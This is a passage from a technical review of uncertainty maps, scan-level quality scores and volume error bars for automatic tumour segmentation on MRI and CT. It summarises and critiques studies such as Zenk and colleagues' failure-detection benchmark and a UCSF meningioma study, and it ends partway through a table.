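All these tests count a voxel as wrong if it differs from one approved outline. In *Is segmentation uncertainty useful?*, Czolbe, Arnavaz and colleagues (2021) asked whether uncertainty coincides with errors or only with places where experts disagree. They compared a single U-Net, an ensemble of four U-Nets, a U-Net with dropout and a Probabilistic U-Net on photographs of skin lesions, each outlined by one expert, and CT images of lung lesions, each outlined separately by four radiologists.

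Uncertainty was higher both where the models were wrong and where radiologists disagreed. On each dataset, all four methods were more uncertain about wrong pixels than right ones, and for the lung lesions this held even after the researchers excluded the pixels on which radiologists disagreed. The models' median uncertainty was below 0.1 bits where all four radiologists agreed and above 0.7 bits where they did not, with little difference between three-to-one and two-to-two splits. The single U-Net did about as well as the more elaborate methods.

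The team then used uncertainty to choose which images experts should label next, but this produced worse networks than choosing at random. The most uncertain images were the ones on which the experts contradicted each other, so labelling them added little reliable information. A doctor who checks the flagged voxels on a blurred tumour edge may have the same problem, since many of them will have no agreed correct label.

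### The uncertain rim

In most maps, uncertainty is concentrated along the predicted edge of the tumour, because the network's probability falls from near 1 inside to near 0 outside, and entropy is highest near 0.5. This happens whether or not the predicted edge is in the right place.

An uncertainty map that flags a thin band around the tumour's edge can flag many correct voxels, even if it captures every error. With 1 mm³ voxels, a spherical tumour with a radius of 15 mm contains about 14,100 voxels, and a band reaching 1 mm to either side of its surface contains about 5,700. If the map flags exactly this band, all the network's errors lie within it, and the outline has the right volume, a Dice of 0.90 means that about 2,800 voxels are wrong, or half of those flagged. At a Dice of 0.95, only a quarter of the flagged voxels are wrong. This share keeps falling as the network improves, unless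 the band also gets narrower.

In *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty–Error Correlation*, Saumya B (2025) trained a U-Net on two-dimensional MRI slices of gliomas, meningiomas and pituitary tumours, ran it 50 times per slice with dropout, and correlated the variance of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, with the map of errors. Depending on how the training images had been altered, the correlation was 0.30 to 0.38 over the whole slice and −0.001 to 0.046 along the edge of the predicted tumour.

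Saumya B calls the whole-slice correlation weak, but a correlation with a rare event is low even for a good map. If a share q of the pixels is wrong, the rank correlation equals

(2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3q(1 − q)).

The network trained on unaltered images got about 0.6% of pixels wrong, as estimated from its precision, its recall and the share of tumour in the slices. With so few errors, even a perfect ranking of pixels by uncertainty would have a rank correlation with error of only 0.13. The measured value was 0.11, which corresponds to an error-detection AUROC of about 0.92. The result at the tumour edge is more worrying. Errors are common there, so a good uncertainty map could reach a much higher correlation, and a value near zero means that the variance was little better than guessing at distinguishing misplaced stretches of the edge from correct ones.

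The study covered only variance from dropout, and it appears to have split the 3,064 slices at random instead of by patient, so slices of the same tumour could have been in both the training and test data.

Other uncertainty measures may flag more than the edge. *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation* (2019) shows a high-grade glioma in which a network had marked too much tissue. Uncertainty from dropout flagged the border and only a small part of the excess, whereas uncertainty from altered copies of the scan flagged all of it. This is one illustrative case, but it agrees with the evidential maps of Li and colleagues.

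### Training uncertainty to match errors

Since calibration and ranking are different properties, training for one need not improve the other. Mody (2026), in *Automated quality assurance of deep learning contours in head-and-neck radiotherapy*, a doctoral thesis, tested this on outlines for radiotherapy of the head and neck. Mody trained networks to be uncertain where they were wrong, using a measure called accuracy versus uncertainty:

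AvU = (accurate and certain + inaccurate and uncertain) / all voxels.

In the example at the start of this section, AvU is (810 + 100) / 1,100 = 0.83. The standard count cannot be used directly in training, because a small change to the network usually leaves every voxel in the same category. Mody therefore used a smooth version. *Improving Uncertainty-Error Correspondence in Deep Bayesian Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) gives the total loss as cross-entropy plus the AvU loss weighted by α.

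When testing the uncertainty maps, Mody counted only errors large enough to need correction and ignored small deviations like those between two doctors. This way of counting is closer to clinical use than the BraTS scoring. Training with the AvU loss improved both calibration and the match between uncertainty and error, on familiar data and on data from other sources. The resulting model located errors at least as well as an ensemble, with fewer parameters. Training aimed at calibration did not necessarily improve error detection.

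An earlier experiment in the thesis supports the same conclusion. Mody compared dropout with Flipout, a method that randomly varies the network's parameters at each run. With cross-entropy training, the two had similar calibration errors, but the Flipout network was uncertain about more of the areas it had labelled wrongly. A department comparing two products by calibration error alone would miss such a difference. The thesis concerns head-and-neck outlines, so researchers would still need to repeat the comparison on brain tumours.

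AvU also has a weakness, because a blank map in the example would score 900 / 1,100 = 0.82, almost as much as the real one. The difference practically disappears if you count healthy background too. Mehta and colleagues rejected a similar measure for BraTS because about 99.9% of the voxels are healthy.

### Letting the software correct the outline

If uncertainty marks errors, a program could use it to correct some of them without a doctor. *Automatic Brain Tumor Segmentation Based on Cascaded Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) passed the uncertainty to a conditional random field, which revises each voxel's label based on its neighbours, and reported better outlines.

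*A Bayesian deep segmentation framework for glioblastoma tumor segmentation using follow-up MRIs* (2025) describes GBSUN, a newer network for scans taken after surgery and radiotherapy. The researchers noticed that networks often label tumour as background on these scans because the tumour is small and broken up. GBSUN uses Flipout layers and segments each scan up to 1,000 times, giving every voxel a mean score and a variance for healthy background and for each tumour label. It calculates a threshold from the background's mean and variance. If a tumour label's mean score exceeds the threshold, GBSUN changes the voxel from background to that label. If several labels qualify, it chooses the one with the lowest variance.

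The rule only adds voxels to the tumour outline. It can recover missed tumour, but it cannot remove a blood vessel that the network has wrongly marked as tumour, and it may add healthy tissue.

| | Trained with help from preoperative scans | Full GBSUN |
|---|---|---|
| Dice, FLAIR abnormality | 0.803 | 0.833 |
| Dice, enhancing tumour | 0.898 | 0.901 |
| Dice, dead tissue | 0.865 | 0.931 |

The two networks in the table differ in the Flipout layers as well as the relabelling rule, and the researchers did not test GBSUN with the rule switched off. We therefore cannot tell from the table how much the uncertainty contributed. The largest gain, for dead tissue, is also the least reliable, because only 47 of the 311 scans contained any, which leaves about five in a test set of 31. The reported confidence interval for the score of 0.931 is 0.887 to 0.928, which excludes the score itself and suggests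 a mistake in the calculation. For enhancing tumour, where a missed area matters most, the gain is 0.003.

### Whole lesions, and the ones that leave no mark

A doctor looking at a scan with many small lesions may prefer one score for each lesion to a score for every voxel. Molchanova, Raina and colleagues (2023), in *Structural-Based Uncertainty in Deep Learning Across Anatomical Scales*, developed such a score for multiple sclerosis, a disease that causes scattered lesions in the brain's white matter. Each network in an ensemble of five outlines the lesions separately. For each lesion L in the combined outline, the score is

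LSU = 1 − (1/5) Σ IoU(L, Lₘ),

where Lₘ is the best-matching lesion from network m, and IoU, intersection over union, is the number of voxels in both outlines divided by the number in either. If four networks match the lesion with an IoU of 0.8 and the fifth does not mark it at all, the score is 1 − 3.2/5 = 0.36.

To test the score, the team replaced lesions with correct ones one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and tracked the percentage of marked lesions that were real. A score that ranked false lesions as the most uncertain would make this percentage rise quickly. The table gives the average height of the resulting curve for ensembles of nnU-Nets.

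| Test scans | Random order | LSU | Average voxel entropy | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33, same sources as training | 86.7 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 95.7 |
| 99, other hospitals | 90.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 96.5 |
| 162, a further hospital | 88.6 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 96.4 |

Both lesion scores achieved between 54% and 60% of the possible improvement over a random ordering. With these networks, the new score was no better than averaging the entropy of the lesion's voxels, although it had a small advantage with a weaker network. In the equivalent test on single voxels, entropy achieved about 94% of the possible improvement on the first set of scans, but easy background voxels inflate that figure.

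Only lesions that the network has marked can have a lesion score, so Molchanova and colleagues could test the score on false lesions but not on missed ones. In their results, missed lesions increased more than any other error at other hospitals. From the first set of scans to the second, the share of marked lesions that were real rose from 0.76 to 0.83, while the combined score for lesion detection fell from 0.70 to 0.50. These averages imply that the ensemble found roughly 65% of the lesions in the first set and 36% in the second.

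A voxel map can in principle mark a missed lesion, and the team saw some high-uncertainty areas that corresponded to missed lesions. This only works if the network gives at least some of the lesion's voxels a tumour probability noticeably above zero. If it gives every voxel of a small meningioma a probability of 0.01, the map looks the same there as it does over healthy brain.

The challenge score also gives researchers little reason to work on this problem. In the earlier example of a 10,000-voxel tumour and a missed second tumour of 100 voxels, flagging the whole missed tumour would raise Dice on the unflagged voxels from 0.895 to 0.90. That would add less than 0.002 to the QU-BraTS score at a single threshold, whereas flagging 5% of the correctly marked tumour would lower it by 0.017, about ten times as much.

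## Can a score pick out the scans on which segmentation failed?

A department that cannot check every outline closely needs one score per scan, so that staff can accept the most confident outlines after a quick look and spend their time on the others. In *Soft Dice Confidence*, Borges, Pacheco and Silva (2024) argue that sorting whole scans this way saves more work than flagging single voxels, because a specialist who corrects a flagged patch usually has to look at the whole scan anyway. A scan-level score only has to rank failed outlines below good ones, so it does not have to be calibrated or show where the error is.

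### From a map to one number

A scan-level score is usually the average of the uncertainty map over all voxels. This average mostly measures tumour size, because uncertainty is concentrated along the tumour's edge and a large tumour has more edge. Suppose two spherical tumours each have an uncertain band extending 1 mm either side of the surface. Every voxel in the band has an entropy of 0.8 bits, half of them are wrong, and the brain has 1.3 million voxels.

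| | Small tumour | Large tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 10 mm | 20 mm |
| Tumour voxels | 4,190 | 33,510 |
| Uncertain voxels | 2,520 | 10,060 |
| Wrong voxels | 1,260 | 5,030 |
| Dice | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Average entropy over the brain (bits) | 0.0016 | 0.0062 |
| Average entropy inside the outline (bits) | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The average over the brain is four times as high for the large tumour, so staff would review that outline first, although it is the better one. Averaging only inside the outline ranks the two correctly, but it ignores any tumour that the network left out and gives no score if the network marks nothing. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), a study of anatomical structures on CT and MRI, therefore counts entirely missed structures separately, as undetectable failures.

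Some other summaries leave out a band along the edge before averaging, and others take the most uncertain block of 10 × 10 × 10 voxels. Researchers have also trained small statistical models to predict Dice from a few features, such as the outline's size, its number of separate pieces, and the average confidence inside it, outside it and along its edge.

Borges and colleagues instead put the network's probabilities into the Dice formula in place of the expert's labels:

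SDC = 2 Σ pŷ / (Σ p + Σ ŷ),

where ŷ is 1 for a voxel that the network marked and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network marks 1,000 voxels with an average probability of 0.9, and the probabilities of all the voxels outside add up to 100. The score is then 1,800 / 2,000 = 0.90. Healthy voxels with a probability near zero add almost nothing, so the size of the brain does not matter.

Borges and colleagues proved that, if the probabilities are correct and voxels are wrong independently of one another, this score is within 1% of the best possible once the probabilities inside the outline add up to about 17. On six medical imaging tasks, it did better than the existing scores that need no extra data for tuning. But the score can be misleading when the probabilities are wrong. A network that gives 0.99 to every voxel inside its outline and almost zero to every voxel outside gets a score of about 0.99,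 even if the outline is in the wrong place.

### Comparing several outlines

An ensemble can provide a scan-level score without an uncertainty map. Each network draws its own outline, and the software calculates the Dice score for every pair of outlines and averages the results. Five networks form ten pairs. If four of them agree with one another at 0.95 and the fifth agrees with each of the others at only 0.50, the average is (6 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.50) / 10 = 0.77. Roy and colleagues introduced this score in 2019 for dropout, where each pass through the network produces one outline.

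Dice divides the overlap by the size of the outlines, so pairwise Dice depends on tumour size just as the true score does. If the networks differ from one another by as many voxels as they differ from the expert, the two spherical tumours get pairwise Dice scores of 0.85 and 0.92. Pairwise Dice ignores voxels that every network labels as healthy.

Pairwise Dice has the same weakness with small lesions as Dice itself. Suppose five networks draw a tumour of 10,000 voxels identically, but only two of them mark a second lesion of 100 voxels. The score is 0.997, so the scan would have one of the highest confidence scores in the department, although the networks disagree about whether the patient has a second tumour. If all five miss the lesion, the score is exactly 1.

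### Predicting the quality of an outline

Another approach is to train a separate network that takes a scan and an outline and predicts the outline's Dice score. This network can check outlines from any source, including software that does not output probabilities. But it has to learn from bad outlines, and a good segmentation network produces few of them.

Qiu, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2024) trained *QCResUNet* to predict an outline's Dice score and mark the wrong voxels in each tumour region. To produce flawed outlines for training, they trained two kinds of segmentation network on seven different selections of the four MRI sequences and collected outlines while the networks were still learning. They also rotated, shifted and stretched the experts' outlines. This gave them about 98,000 training examples from BraTS 2021 patients.

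Reverse classification accuracy needs far less labelled data. *Reverse Classification Accuracy* (2017) describes the procedure:

1. Train a new, simple segmentation program on one scan only, treating the outline under test as if it were correct.
2. Run this program on a small set of reference scans that experts have outlined.
3. Calculate the Dice score on each reference scan, and take the best one as the estimate for the outline under test.

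A program trained on a bad outline should do badly on every reference scan, so one good result suggests the outline was good. *Automated Quality Control in Image Segmentation* (2019) applied the method to heart MRI from the UK Biobank, a large health study. Training a new program for every scan is slow, so *ConfIC-RCA* (2025) replaces this step with models that can do a segmentation task from a few examples without further training.

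The method suits hearts better than tumours. Hearts have about the same position and shape in every patient, but tumours vary, so a program trained on one glioblastoma may fail on all the reference tumours even if the outline it was trained on was perfect. Qiu and colleagues compared this method with their own network, a plain image network trained for the same task, and a statistical model that predicts Dice from features of a dropout uncertainty map. The table gives the average error in the predicted Dice score.

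| Method | BraTS 2021 (251 patients) | Sub-Saharan Africa (40 patients) | Washington University (175 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of Qiu and colleagues | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.087 |
| Plain image network | 0.070 | 0.077 | 0.103 |
| Features of the uncertainty map | 0.144 | 0.165 | 0.187 |
| Reverse classification accuracy | 0.315 | 0.302 | 0.308 |

The test outlines were spread evenly over Dice scores from 0 to 1, so guessing 0.5 every time would give an average error of about 0.25. Reverse classification accuracy had a larger error than that, although its estimates still had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.62 with the true scores. The trained networks did much better, even on patients from hospitals outside the training data. The plain network was almost as good as the more elaborate one, which suggests that the large and varied training set mattered most.

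A score with an average error of 0.06 to 0.09 can separate a failed outline from a good one, but can't tell a Dice of 0.88 from one of 0.94. The even spread of quality also makes the task easier than it would be in a clinic, where most outlines are good. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) similarly object to artificially bad outlines because they may represent failures that would never occur in practice. Such outlines also prevent a fair comparison with ensembles, since no ensemble produced them.

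### The risk-coverage curve

Comparing these scores fairly requires a common measure. Many studies set a threshold for failure and calculate the AUROC, but the choice of threshold is arbitrary. *IMPACT-Seg* counts a Dice below 0.7 as a failure, while a study of the hippocampus uses 0.82. The risk-coverage curve needs no threshold. It plots the average risk of the accepted outlines against coverage. The risk of an outline is 1 − Dice, and coverage is the share of scans whose outlines the department accepts, starting with the most confident. The area under the curve (AURC) is its average height, and a lower AURC is better.

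Zenk and colleagues give an example with four scans whose risks are 0.10, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.72. The table shows the curve for a score that ranks the scans perfectly and for two that each make one mistake.

| | Perfect order | Best two scans swapped | Worst two scans swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk, 1 scan accepted | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average risk, 2 scans accepted | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
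| Average risk, 3 scans accepted | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Average risk, all accepted | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| AURC | 0.335 | 0.435 | 0.336 |
| Rank correlation with risk | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The rank correlation is the same for both mistakes, but the AURC is much worse when the score places a poor outline ahead of a good one. An uninformative score has an expected AURC equal to the average risk of all the scans, 0.51 in this example. The AURC also falls if the segmentation network improves. Zenk and colleagues consider this an advantage because a department relies on the network and the score together.

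A drawback of the AURC for clinical use is that it gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including levels at which staff would reject most outlines. A department that accepts three of the four scans gets the same result whether or not the score swaps the best two, yet that swap raises the AURC by 0.1. A department with a fixed review capacity would learn more from the average risk at its own level of coverage.

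### Five kinds of scan

Zenk and colleagues tested the main approaches on five sets of 3D scans. In four, some of the test patients differed from the training patients. For brain tumours, only 26 of the 235 training patients had lower-grade gliomas, which are often harder to outline, compared with half of the 100 test patients. The researchers trained 25 networks per dataset and grouped them into five ensembles of five. The table gives the ensembles' average AURC with each of three scores.

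| Dataset | Training scans | Change in the test scans | Pairwise Dice | Quality prediction | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, MRI | 235 | More lower-grade tumours | 0.105 | 0.110 | 0.166 |
| Kidney tumour, CT | 367 | None | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.143 |
| Heart, MRI | 190 | Other scanner makers | 0.118 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| Covid-19 in the lung, CT | 160 | Other institutions | 0.240 | 0.298 | 0.331 |
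| Prostate, MRI | 26 | Other institutions | 0.230 | 0.302 | 0.234 |

Within each row, the three scores rank the same outlines, so the differences in results come entirely from the ranking. On brain tumours, accepting outlines by pairwise Dice instead of average entropy raised the mean Dice of the accepted outlines by 0.06, averaged over all levels of coverage.

With a single network, a brain tumour scan's average entropy was almost useless for picking out failed segmentations, with an AURC of 0.201 and a rank correlation of 0.10 with the outline's true quality. Wong and colleagues did get some information from average entropy when they sorted patients by it, but Zenk and colleagues saw no clear benefit over a random order on this dataset. Averaging only inside the outline, excluding its edge, raised the correlation to 0.53, and pairwise Dice in an ensemble reached a correlation of 0.88.

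Most of this improvement came from the summary method, not from the number of networks. Dropout with average entropy had the same AURC as a single network, 0.201, but dropout with pairwise Dice reached 0.113, almost as good as the ensemble. A department that can train only one network could therefore use dropout, if the network has dropout layers.

Pairwise Dice is not distorted by tumour size and needs no training data of its own. The trained quality predictor did much worse on the prostate, probably because it had only 26 scans to learn from. Risk was also measured with Dice, which could have favoured pairwise Dice in the comparison. Zenk and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a risk based on the distance between boundaries, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed.

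Pairwise Dice still misses errors that the networks share. In one kidney scan, all five networks marked masses outside the kidneys as tumour, and their agreement was so high that the score would not have flagged the failure. On brain tumours, many errors came from the non-enhancing part of the tumour core, where the networks usually disagreed.

A method that detects unfamiliar scans may not detect failed segmentations. One method Zenk and colleagues tested measures how far the network's internal features for a scan are from those for the training scans. It was the best on most datasets at detecting scans from other sources, but among the weaker ones at detecting failures. Its AURC on brain tumours was 0.153.

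van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, show both the use and the limits of detecting unfamiliar scans, on MRI of the prostate. Their network ran 50 times per scan with dropout. Mutual information averaged over the scan completely separated ten scans of an MRI type missing from the training data from the usual ones. On those ten scans, the network's Dice for the prostate averaged 0.65, compared with 0.86 on the usual test scans. But the standard deviation was 0.16, so some outlines were probably acceptable, and an alarm based only on unfamiliarity would have stopped those too.

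Later work supports the verdict on the plain average but does not settle the one on pairwise Dice. In *Better than Average*, Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026) compared ways of summarising an uncertainty map on ten datasets, including tissue under the microscope, lung nodules and street scenes. The plain average ranked last for detecting failures. The best summary overall was the average of the most uncertain pixels, using as many pixels as the outline contains, but no summary was best on every dataset. Their main comparison does not include pairwise Dice. Nor does the one by Borges and colleagues, which covers only scores computed from one probability map.

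Zenk and colleagues note that earlier experiments on similar brain tumour data found dropout better than ensembles, which conflicts with part of the result. They suggest that differences in the test patients or the dropout settings may explain this. Pairwise Dice is still the best-supported scan-level score for brain tumours, but most of the evidence comes from 100 patients with untreated gliomas. The researchers did not test it on scans taken after surgery, where outlines fail more often.

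### Deliberately degraded brain scans

Zenk and colleagues' brain tumour test changed the mix of patients but not the quality of the images. Shet and colleagues did the opposite, using data from BraTS-GoAT, a challenge on how well networks generalise across kinds of brain tumour. They cross-validated five nnU-Nets, testing each on the patients it had not trained on. Over all 1,351 patients, the mean Dice was 0.925 for the whole tumour, 0.909 for the core and 0.869 for enhancing tumour, and the medians were between 0.936 and 0.964. Much of the boundary error for enhancing tumour came from the 33 patients who had none, because the network sometimes wrongly marked a small enhancing area.

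They then compared one network with their ensemble of three on the 271 held-out patients. On undegraded scans, the ensemble was slightly better at almost everything:

- Dice rose by 0.003 to 0.007, depending on the region.
- ECE fell by about 0.01 in every region.
- The error-detection AUROC rose by 0.004 to 0.009, from about 0.87.
- The mean HD95 improved for enhancing tumour, from 13.6 to 12.1 mm, but worsened for the tumour core, from 3.1 to 4.3 mm.

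These gains are small, given that the ensemble takes three times as long to train. Shet and colleagues also tested whether the ensemble is more useful on poor scans. They degraded the same 271 scans by adding random noise, blurring the images, changing the contrast, or imposing a bias field (a gradual drift in brightness across the image), and kept the experts' outlines unchanged. Noise and contrast changes hardly affected the automated outlines.

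The most severe bias field changed the brightness by up to 80% and lowered the single network's Dice, averaged over the three regions, from 0.900 to 0.882. The network became less accurate without becoming much less confident: its average uncertainty rose by only about 5%, while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose by about 25%, from 0.077 to 0.096. The disagreement between the three networks rose by 23% under the same bias field and by 31% under the most severe blur.

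Poor images therefore affected disagreement more than they affected a single network's confidence, but the percentages exaggerate the difference. Shet and colleagues measured disagreement as a variance, which grows with the square of the spread. A 23% rise in variance means the probabilities were about 11% further apart, so the effect on disagreement was closer to twice the effect on the single network's confidence than to five times.

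The experiment also did not test whether disagreement can pick out individual scans. The 23% rise was in the average over all patients, and if disagreement normally varies between patients by much more than that, a degraded scan would not stand out. Dice fell by only 0.018, so the degradation probably caused few new failures to detect. Shet and colleagues measured uncertainty only in the region around the network's and the expert's outlines combined, and a hospital has no expert outline for a new scan. The evidence that disagreement can identify failed segmentations is therefore indirect, whereas Zenk and colleagues tested their scores against the quality of each outline.

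On the challenge's official validation set, the average of the five cross-validated networks had a mean Dice 0.05 to 0.10 lower than the internal results. Over about 450 patients, it scored 0.875 for the whole tumour, 0.814 for the core and 0.782 for enhancing tumour. The comparison is not exact, because the internal figures came from single networks that also averaged their predictions over mirrored copies of each scan. Averaging five networks should have raised the official score and leaving out the mirrored copies should have lowered it, but neither is likely to explain a gap this large.

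Much of the drop came from a minority of patients. The median HD95 for the whole tumour was 2.2 mm, but the mean was 17.1 mm. Excluding the 6% to 12% of cases with an HD95 above 50 mm lowered the means for the three regions to between 2.8 and 4.5 mm. In 16% to 19% of cases, the networks missed part of a tumour that had several separate sites, often a small satellite lesion. On average, they missed 1.6 to 2.5 lesions per patient and marked 0.3 to 1.1 that did not exist.

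These are the failures that a scan-level score most needs to catch and that pairwise Dice is least likely to show, because a small satellite lesion barely affects overlap. Shet and colleagues could not check whether disagreement would have flagged them because the challenge did not release the expert outlines for those patients.

### How many scans would staff have to review?

A department cannot work out from an AURC how many scans it would have to review or how many failures would get through. Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering this in *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*. They combined three existing programs that outline the hippocampus, a small brain structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. They averaged the entropy over the area any program had marked, plus a one-voxel margin. They chose the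 alarm threshold on 30% of the outlines and tested it on the rest.

Entropy flagged 91.7% of the outlines with a Dice below 0.82, and 44.2% of the outlines it flagged were that poor. Variance and mutual information flagged 83% of the poor outlines, with a precision of about 35%. The researchers estimate that staff would have to review about 35 of every 100 outlines, and that 15 of those would be failures and 20 false alarms. For comparison, they cite a quality-control network for fetal brain scans that found 74% of the failures with a precision of 55%.

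The hippocampus study had only 59 patients with expert outlines, or 118 hippocampi, so the 91.7% is probably based on little more than a dozen failures. The researchers also set a separate threshold for each dataset. In a second experiment, entropy increased with motion blur in brain scans, but it did not reliably distinguish good scans from medium ones. Healthy and shrunken hippocampi differ little in size, unlike tumours, so the plain average is less misleading for hippocampi than for tumours.

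Precision depends heavily on how often outlines fail. The estimate per 100 outlines implies that about 16 outlines fail and that the score wrongly flags about 24% of the good ones. If only 5% failed, the same score would flag about 270 of 1,000 outlines, and fewer than one in five of the flagged outlines would be failures.

A better score would reduce the work considerably. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outlines fail, and a score flags 90% of the failures and passes 90% of the good outlines. It flags 45 failures and 95 good outlines, and misses 5 failures. Staff would check 140 outlines, about three for each failure they find, instead of 20 if they checked all 1,000. The second column of the table shows the same score where failures are rarer. In the third, a new scanner doubles the number of failures, and the score flags only 60% of them because the networks more often assign high confidence to wrong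 outlines.

| | Usual scans | Rarer failures | New scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failed outlines | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Failures that the score flags | 45 | 9 | 60 |
| Good outlines that the score flags | 95 | 99 | 90 |
| Total to review | 140 | 108 | 150 |
| Share of reviewed outlines that failed | 32% | 8% | 40% |
| Failures let through | 5 | 1 | 40 |

With the new scanner, staff would review only ten more scans than before, and a larger share of them would be real failures, so the score would seem to be working well. But it would miss eight times as many failures. A department could notice this only by also checking some unflagged scans. The risk would be greater if the department let the AI handle confident cases alone, because nobody would then look at the 40 failed outlines. Error bars on tumour volume can similarly become inaccurate at a second hospital.

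## How reliable are the error bars on tumour volume?

An error bar on tumour volume is a confidence score in a unit that doctors already use. Software might report that a meningioma measures 11 millilitres, with a 95% interval of 10 to 12. If such intervals are reliable, the true volume lies inside them in 95 of every 100 reports. Researchers check this on patients whose tumours experts have outlined, by measuring the share of true volumes that fall inside the intervals, called the empirical coverage. The best intervals come close to their target coverage on patients similar to those used to develop the software. On patients from another hospital, or with a different mix of tumour types, coverage has fallen by 10 to about 50 percentage points.

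### Telling growth from measurement error

Doctors monitor many meningiomas instead of treating them. European guidelines recommend a scan every year for the first five years, then every two years. *Growth dynamics of untreated meningiomas* (Strand, Wågø and colleagues, 2023) followed 235 such patients in Norway for a median of five years. Of the tumours, 59% grew, 27% stayed stable and 14% shrank. Only 13 patients had surgery.

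The usual two-dimensional criterion for growth is an increase of at least 25% in the product of two perpendicular diameters. A tumour that keeps its shape has grown by 40% in volume when it reaches that threshold (1.25^1.5 = 1.40). Volume cut-offs are lower. Strand and colleagues used 15%, and *Early Prediction of Volumetric Progression in Sellar–Parasellar Meningiomas Using Delta Radiomics*, a study of patients treated with focused radiation, used 20%.

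A 15% increase in volume moves a tumour's edge very little. The median tumour in the Norwegian study measured 2.6 ml at diagnosis. If it were a sphere, 15% growth would move its surface outwards by 0.4 mm, less than half a voxel. Strand and colleagues measured 20 tumours a second time, found a typical error of about 9%, and chose a threshold of 15% to be cautious.

No single cut-off for growth suits every tumour, because measurement error depends on tumour size. In *Defining tumor growth in vestibular schwannomas*, five observers outlined 100 benign tumours of the hearing and balance nerve. An observer's volume could differ from the group's average by about 27% for the smallest quarter of the tumours and by about 7% for the largest quarter. A clinician using the common 20% cut-off would therefore mistake some measurement error for growth in small tumours and miss real growth in large ones.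 An interval calculated for each scan could be narrow for a large, well-defined tumour and wide for a small one that touches a venous sinus.

Volumes without error bars can help detect growth, but they also raise false alarms. Fathallah-Shaykh, Sotoudeh and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing growth in low-grade gliomas*, studied 56 slow-growing gliomas. When physicians corrected the AI's outlines, a statistical test on the volumes detected growth a median of 21 months earlier than the radiologists' reports did. Without the corrections, the test wrongly detected growth in 4 of 16 stable cases. The test compares each new volume with the patient's earlier ones, so it needs several scans before it can estimate the noise, whereas an error bar is available from the first scan.

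Errors in volume can also change how doctors classify a response to treatment. In *Automated segmentation performance and uncertainty in pediatric diffuse midline gliomas*, Laslo, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) compared manual and automatic volumes in 51 patients with tumours deep in the brain. Using the automatic volumes changed the response category of 10 patients. Most of the 10 had stable or growing tumours that appeared to be shrinking, because the network marked too little tumour on scans taken after treatment.

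Volume measurement is not yet routine. *Identification of key elements in MRI reporting of intracranial meningiomas*, a survey of clinical experts in Germany, found that they preferred to report three diameters. It also notes that researchers have not yet shown that the benefit of measuring volume outweighs the extra effort.

### The UCSF meningioma study

Guennoun and colleagues, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), trained their networks on 1,655 contrast-enhanced T1 scans from 788 patients with meningiomas, including some taken after surgery. An nnU-Net drew most of the training outlines, and the team corrected those that were clearly wrong. For testing, a neuroradiologist, supervised by a more senior colleague, corrected the outlines voxel by voxel on 68 scans from 43 other patients. A second test used scans from 353 patients from Duke University.

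The team built two evidential ensembles of five networks, in which each network outputs a Beta distribution for every voxel. The uniform ensemble has five SegResNets, and the mixed ensemble combines three network designs, with two SegResNets, two SWIN UNETRs and one DiNTS. The team trained each network on its own random resample of the patients. For comparison, they ran dropout networks 20 times per scan, with dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5.

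Both ensembles outlined tumours well, with a median Dice on the UCSF scans of 0.95 for the uniform ensemble and 0.93 for the mixed one. An ordinary ensemble of five SegResNets also reached 0.93. An ensemble of nnU-Nets trained on the same scans reached only 0.77, which is oddly low for the standard baseline, so I would give the gap little weight.

The table shows how the 95% intervals performed. The correlations are between interval width, as a share of tumour volume, and three kinds of error on the UCSF scans.

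| | Mixed ensemble | Uniform ensemble | Dropout (two rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, 68 UCSF scans | 93% | 87% | 66% and 72% |
| Coverage, 353 Duke patients | 72.8% | 60.6% | 17.6% to 20.7% |
| Median Dice, Duke patients | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Correlation with overlap error (1 − Dice) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 and 0.81 |
| Correlation with boundary distance | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Correlation with volume error | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

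In the team's box plots, dropout had the narrowest intervals on both sets of patients. They were clearly too narrow, yet their widths followed the errors about as well as those of the two evidential ensembles, whose intervals were wider. Dropout's intervals therefore indicated which volumes were less certain but understated the uncertainty, which researchers can often correct by rescaling the intervals.

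Some of the correlation probably comes from tumour size, because small tumours tend to have both wider relative intervals and lower Dice scores.

### What the interval counts

The method draws 1,000 samples of the tumour probability for each voxel, choosing one of the five Beta distributions at random each time. It notes the range that contains the middle 95% of the samples, then makes three masks:

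- The baseline mask contains the voxels whose average probability is above 0.5.
- The high-confidence mask contains those whose whole range is above 0.5.
- The inclusive mask contains those whose range reaches 0.5 or higher.

The interval runs from the volume of the high-confidence mask to the volume of the inclusive mask, so its width is the total volume of the voxels whose range crosses 0.5.

This procedure sets the ends of the interval by counting either none or all of the doubtful voxels as tumour. Suppose 10,000 voxels of 1 mm³ are clearly tumour, and another 2,000 along the edge have probability ranges that cross 0.5, half of them with an average above 0.5. The software reports 11.0 ml with an interval of 10.0 to 12.0 ml. If each doubtful voxel has an even chance of being tumour, the true 95% interval for the volume depends on how correlated the voxels are.

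| How the doubtful voxels behave | 95% range of the volume |
|---|---|
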